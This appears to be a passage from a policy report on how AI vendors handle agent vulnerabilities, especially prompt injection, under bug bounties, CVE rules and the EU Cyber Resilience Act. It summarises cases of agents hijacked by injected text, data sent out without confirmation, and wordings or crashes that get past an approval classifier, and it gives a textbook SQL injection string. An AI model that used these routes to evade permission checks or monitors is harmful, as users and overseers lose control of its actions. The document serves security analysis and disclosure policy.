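In most of these entries, the company accepts the risk in writing. The Gmail entry is the closest parallel to prompt injection, because a filter looks for hostile text that an attacker can keep rewriting. Google doesn't treat each forged message that gets through as a new vulnerability. But the harm is different, because a forged email has to persuade a person to act, whereas an agent may act on a hidden instruction before anyone reads it.

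Google is less tolerant of unsafe defaults. As of March 2025, its *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* offered $500 to $3,133.70 for reports of insecure defaults, including excessive permissions, in its own cloud products. Google later decided to change Gemini CLI's automatic trust in project settings, which was consistent with that policy.

Under its main rules, Google also pays $500 for reports of security incidents that involve no technical flaw, such as an employee accidentally making a confidential document public. This covers mistakes by Google's staff that outsiders notice, so it would not compensate a customer whose agent deleted a database. But it shows that a bounty programme can accept reports that involve no attacker and no flaw to patch.

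Google also pays for some reports of unreliable attacks. In one of its worked examples, an attacker can exploit a web flaw only after a million requests. Google lowers the reward for this but still pays $300 for an excellent report. OpenAI's safety programme, by contrast, excludes agent hijacks that work less than half the time. Because this compares two companies, it doesn't show that OpenAI is stricter with agents than with its own ordinary software.

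### Payments for similar harm

Google has separate price lists for flaws in ordinary software and flaws in agents, which allows a comparison within one company. The ordinary software prices are from early 2025 and the agent prices are from October 2025, and Google sorts products differently in the two programmes.

| What the attacker can do | Ordinary flaw | Agent flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Act through the victim's account | $10,000 to $20,000 | Up to $20,000 |
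| Take private data | $13,337 to $31,337 | Up to $15,000 |

The ordinary flaw in the first row is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs inside a web page the victim has open. Like a hijacked agent, it lets the attacker act with the victim's access. Google pays the same maximum for reports of either flaw, and bonuses can raise that to $30,000.

In the second row, ordinary flaws earn higher rewards, and the maximum can rise to $50,000 when particularly sensitive personal data is involved. These flaws generally let an attacker take data directly from Google's servers, perhaps from many accounts. An injection usually reaches one victim at a time, which could justify the lower reward. Google pays the most for flaws that let an attacker run code on its servers, at $75,000 to $101,010 for its main products.

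Anthropic's payments are harder to explain. It paid $100 for the attack on Claude Code Security Review, which it scored 9.4, and $4,800 for a flaw in the Claude Code GitHub Action, which it scored 7.8. The second flaw is the closest available comparison, but it is only partly an ordinary software flaw, because the attacker bypassed an existing safeguard and then used injected text to take over the agent.

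Anthropic paid 48 times as much for the flaw with the lower score. Both attacks relied on prompt injection, so a general policy of paying little for injection can't explain the gap. Anthropic's move to a paid public bounty in May 2026 can't explain it either, because the company received both reports before then.

The action's wider use could matter, because CVSS scores do not usually account for the number of affected users. Anthropic's position that the review tool was not built to resist injection could also matter.

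The $100 may also have been for the security advice that Anthropic added to its documentation, since that is the amount listed for such reports in its May 2026 policy. Google pays a similar amount for ordinary software, $100 to $500 for corrections to documentation that could lead users into an insecure setup. Even if this explains the amount, a documentation reward is odd for a flaw with a score of 9.4, which counts as critical.

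These two payments are not typical of the industry. In the survey by Piao and colleagues, most vendors that published prices for AI flaws paid the same for them as for other flaws.

### How a flaw gets a CVE record

Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) issue CVE records. There were 502 at the end of March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Many are vendors that issue records for their own products.

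The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, set out this process for a flaw that is already public:

1. The person who wants a record contacts the authority with the most appropriate scope, often the vendor.
2. The authority decides whether the behaviour is a vulnerability, which must have a negative effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability.
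3. If the authority refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root has to decide.
4. If the Root finds a vulnerability, it must have another authority assign a record within 72 hours of learning of the refusal.

A vendor therefore decides first whether a flaw is a vulnerability, but its decision isn't final. If the flaw is still secret and the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability, the researcher has to use a dispute procedure.

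The rules mostly set out what authorities "should" do, leave room for judgement, and do not apply to records that predate them. The right-hand column below is an inference about agents.

| Rule | Likely result for agents |
|---|---|
| Defaults that enable direct exploitation should count, but an authority may exclude well-documented ones | Gemini CLI's automatic trust counts, because Google changed it to fix a flaw; Claude Code's disabled sandbox probably doesn't |
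| A well-documented setting that an authorised user changed should not count | Turning off permission checks is not a flaw in the product |
| Getting past an inherently imperfect detector should not count | A new wording that fools auto mode's classifier is not a flaw by itself |
| The type of technology must not be the only reason for a decision | A vendor can't refuse a record simply because the product uses AI |
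| If there is a secure way to use a shared specification, each vulnerable product gets its own record | Separate records for products that use MCP unsafely are appropriate |

The rule on detectors has an exception for techniques that are fundamentally ineffective or have a specific flaw in their code. For example, a bug might qualify if it let text crash auto mode's classifier and make it approve everything.

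Vulners lists CVE-2026-35022, a record for Claude Code that its numbering authority rejected. The disputed behaviour occurs when Claude Code runs without a user present. The authority considered it intended because Anthropic's help text warns people to use this mode only in folders they trust. The warning makes users who read it safer, but it also led to the rejection, which leaves scanners with no record to find.

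OpenAI (2025) generally assigns records to flaws in software it distributes, but not to flaws on its own servers. It also excludes jailbreaks, misconfigurations and fixes that only add an extra layer of defence. A flaw in hosted ChatGPT will therefore usually get no record, whether it involves an agent or is an ordinary web bug. Microsoft, however, gave EchoLeak a record even though it had fixed the flaw on its servers, and Google promises records for critical flaws in its cloud.

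OpenAI's position is hard to reconcile with the rule against deciding by type of technology alone, which lists cloud services as an example. OpenAI could argue that customers have nothing to install when it repairs a server, but a customer whose data might have leaked may still need to investigate. Authorities should publish flaws that require other parties to assess their risk.

Flaws that a new version can fix fit easily into the system for tracking vulnerabilities, as one in OpenAI's Atlas browser shows. NVD's *CVE-2026-11326 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw that gave OpenAI's websites access to powerful browser functions. An attacker could therefore exploit a bug in OpenAI's forum to read a user's browsing history. OpenAI restricted the access in a new version, so users could check their version number to see whether they were safe from this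 flaw. They cannot use a version number to confirm that Atlas is no longer vulnerable to prompt injection in general.

The lack of a CVE record is weak evidence that a product is safe. According to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (August 2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told federal agencies in a directive that the CVE list is not comprehensive and that they should also repair flaws missing from it.

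### Prompt injection in the CVE list

By October 2025, a CVE Program working group had drafted a playbook to clarify when AI problems such as prompt injection should get a CVE record, according to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025). The group stressed that most issues arise in applications and not in the models they use. The programme does not appear to have published a final version of the playbook.

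Keller's *No CVE, no problem?* describes the group's early conclusions. An injection that merely gets past a detector would generally not qualify, but one that exposes personal data or reveals hidden functions could. These conclusions agree with the general rules and with Microsoft's approach of rating an injection by its effects.

Records can also cite a weakness class, a standard description of the underlying mistake. The class for prompt injection is CWE-1427, which covers applications that build prompts in a way that stops the model from telling users' text apart from developers' instructions. In November 2026, CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed 29 records that cited it. The CVE list had already reached 327,000 records in April, so fewer than one in 11,000 cites this class.

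The count greatly understates how many recorded flaws involve prompt injection. Under the definition, indirect injection may belong to a different class if the main mistake was trusting a third-party source. Authorities often file flaws in coding agents under older classes, such as command injection. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used AI agents to sort records from 2021 to 2025 by their relation to AI, so its sorting doesn't depend on the class each authority chose.

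An Anthropic advisory describes a Claude Code flaw that let an attacker read a file and send out its contents without the user's confirmation. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code package* reproduces Anthropic's explanation that a reliable attack needs untrusted text in Claude's context. Anthropic treats the overly broad list of approved commands as the flaw, and injecting this text as a condition of the attack.

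The authorities that issue vulnerability records also disagree about what deserves one. VulnCheck, a security company, issued a record for a chat assistant that revealed its system prompt, and scored the flaw 5.3. Microsoft does not consider revealing a system prompt a vulnerability in its own AI products. GitLab, the software development platform, gave a score of 6.4 to a flaw that let attackers use prompt injection to steal the contents of a private issue, according to GCVE's *CWE 1427*. A researcher had reported it through GitLab's normal bug bounty.

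### Anthropic becomes a numbering authority

The CVE Program made Anthropic a numbering authority on 28 July 2026. *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) gives the scope as vulnerabilities in "software, services, and open-source projects they develop, maintain, or distribute". The article appears to be machine-written, but the quoted wording is typical of a vendor's scope.

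Anthropic therefore decides first whether to issue records for flaws in Claude Code and its other products. It previously relied on other authorities, such as GitHub, which issued the record for the Hugging Face flaw. A later rise in the number of records for Claude would not by itself show that Anthropic's products had become less secure, because Anthropic may now find it easier to publish records.

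Callahan connects the designation with the thousands of flaws that Claude has found in other companies' software, but its scope does not cover those flaws. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a separate role for that work, with a six-month trial. An AI company in the pilot may not assign a record for a product whose vendor is an authority, so Anthropic could not use that role to assign a record for a flaw in a Google agent, for instance.

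The new status gives Anthropic some discretion over whether to issue records of flaws in its own products. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have the same discretion, which the 72-hour rule limits once a flaw is public. If Anthropic had held this status when it received the report on its review tool, it could have issued a record itself, but the designation would not have required it to do so while the flaw was still secret.

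### How long repairs take

None of the four companies appears to promise a deadline for fixing flaws in agents or ordinary products. In the agent cases described earlier, repairs took from four days for the main flaw in the Claude Code GitHub Action to roughly five months for EchoLeak. Those cases are too few and too varied to give a typical time.

Flaws in ordinary software aren't always fixed quickly either. Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 findings from its AI-assisted research that had reached the maintainers of other people's software by 2 November 2026. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629, or about 12% of the total. Some reports may be false alarms and others were probably recent, so the share should rise. Small open-source projects also can't handle reports as fast as Microsoft can. Still, maintainers knew of thousands of findings that they hadn't patched.

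Fixing a flaw also protects an agent less than it protects ordinary software. A server update that closes an SQL injection protects that query against any wording an attacker might try, whereas Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak closed only one route of attack. Companies could make their repair times more informative by saying whether each fix removes the cause of a flaw, blocks a route of attack or lowers the attack's success rate.

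### Is prompt injection an ordinary vulnerability?

SQL injection shows why some experts want a separate category. Suppose a shop's website finds a customer's orders by pasting the name they type into this database query:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'NAME'`

An attacker types `x' OR '1'='1` as their name. The database treats the quotation mark after the x as the end of the name and the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns everyone's orders.

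The standard fix is a parameterised query. The website first sends the command with an empty slot for the name, and the database works out the command's structure. The website then sends the name separately. The database can only compare this name with those in its table, so nothing the attacker types can become a command.

David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues that prompt injection is unlike SQL injection because a language model has no separate slot for data that keeps it from being treated as instructions. On this view, a vendor that promised a complete fix would mislead its customers.

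Piao and colleagues set out the opposing view, that a command leaking sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it exploits SQL or a language model. The victim loses the same data either way. Vendors can often classify agent flaws under their existing rules, for example by treating a hijack as unauthorised access.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* uses SQL injection to support a third position. In the shop example, the database worked as designed, and the mistake was in the website, which let strangers write part of the query. NVIDIA argues that a model under attack also works as designed, so any CVE record should go to the application that failed to control access or detect the hostile input. It makes a possible exception for a model deliberately poisoned during training. NVIDIA produces AI models, so it benefits from a rule that assigns most flaws to applications.

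NVIDIA asks whether a vulnerability record would help users find and repair a problem in a particular model or would only restate a problem that all models have. A record saying "this version lets the agent contact Hugging Face without asking" is useful by that test, because users can install a version that doesn't. "This model is vulnerable to prompt injection" fails the test because it applies to every model. The test works less well when no setting or update would remove the danger and users can protect themselves only by no longer connecting the agent to their mail.

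Judging flaws only by their outcome also makes them hard to count. If an attacker can reword a successful email in a thousand ways, the outcome alone doesn't show whether there is one flaw or a thousand. Under the CVE rules, problems count as separate flaws if each can be fixed independently. For agents, that usually means counting the tools and permissions an attacker can misuse rather than the wordings of the email.

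Vendors have also never eliminated some classes of flaws in ordinary software. Programmers have made memory errors for decades, and Microsoft still rates and repairs exploitable ones in Windows. Expecting more of these errors is no reason to ignore the current ones. Those who favor treating prompt injection differently can reply that, unlike a memory error, an injection may have no specific location in the code and no reliable repair.

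Treating repair and disclosure as separate questions narrows the disagreement. The National Cyber Security Centre's argument supports limiting what a hijacked agent can reach and not promising that it will resist every injection, but it doesn't justify giving a successful data theft a lower severity rating or leaving customers uninformed. The CVE rules direct authorities to assign records whether or not a fix exists, so companies shouldn't withhold information about a specific, harmful attack route just because they can't fully fix it.

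### Reporting duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU, including products from American companies. The Act's reporting duties start on 11 September 2026, according to a June issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026). A manufacturer that learns that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning to the authorities.

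The Act applies to "products with digital elements". A coding agent installed on a user's computer fits this description more clearly than one that runs entirely on the vendor's servers, although the Act also covers remote processing that an installed product needs to function.

The Act requires companies to report an exploited flaw only after a real attack. LayerX's calendar demonstration would not have triggered this duty, because no malicious attacker was involved. The theft of Cline's publishing credentials is closer to what the Act describes, but it happened in February, before the duty began. Accidents such as the PocketOS deletion involve no exploited flaw, though the Act's separate duty to report severe incidents affecting a product's security might cover some of them.

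A vendor could argue that a hijack exploited intended behaviour rather than a vulnerability. That argument may be harder to make under the Act than under a bug-bounty policy, because the Act defines a vulnerability as any weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. It is unclear how regulators will apply this definition to prompt injection. Vendors send the early warnings to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, so outsiders may not learn of an attack even when it is reported on time.
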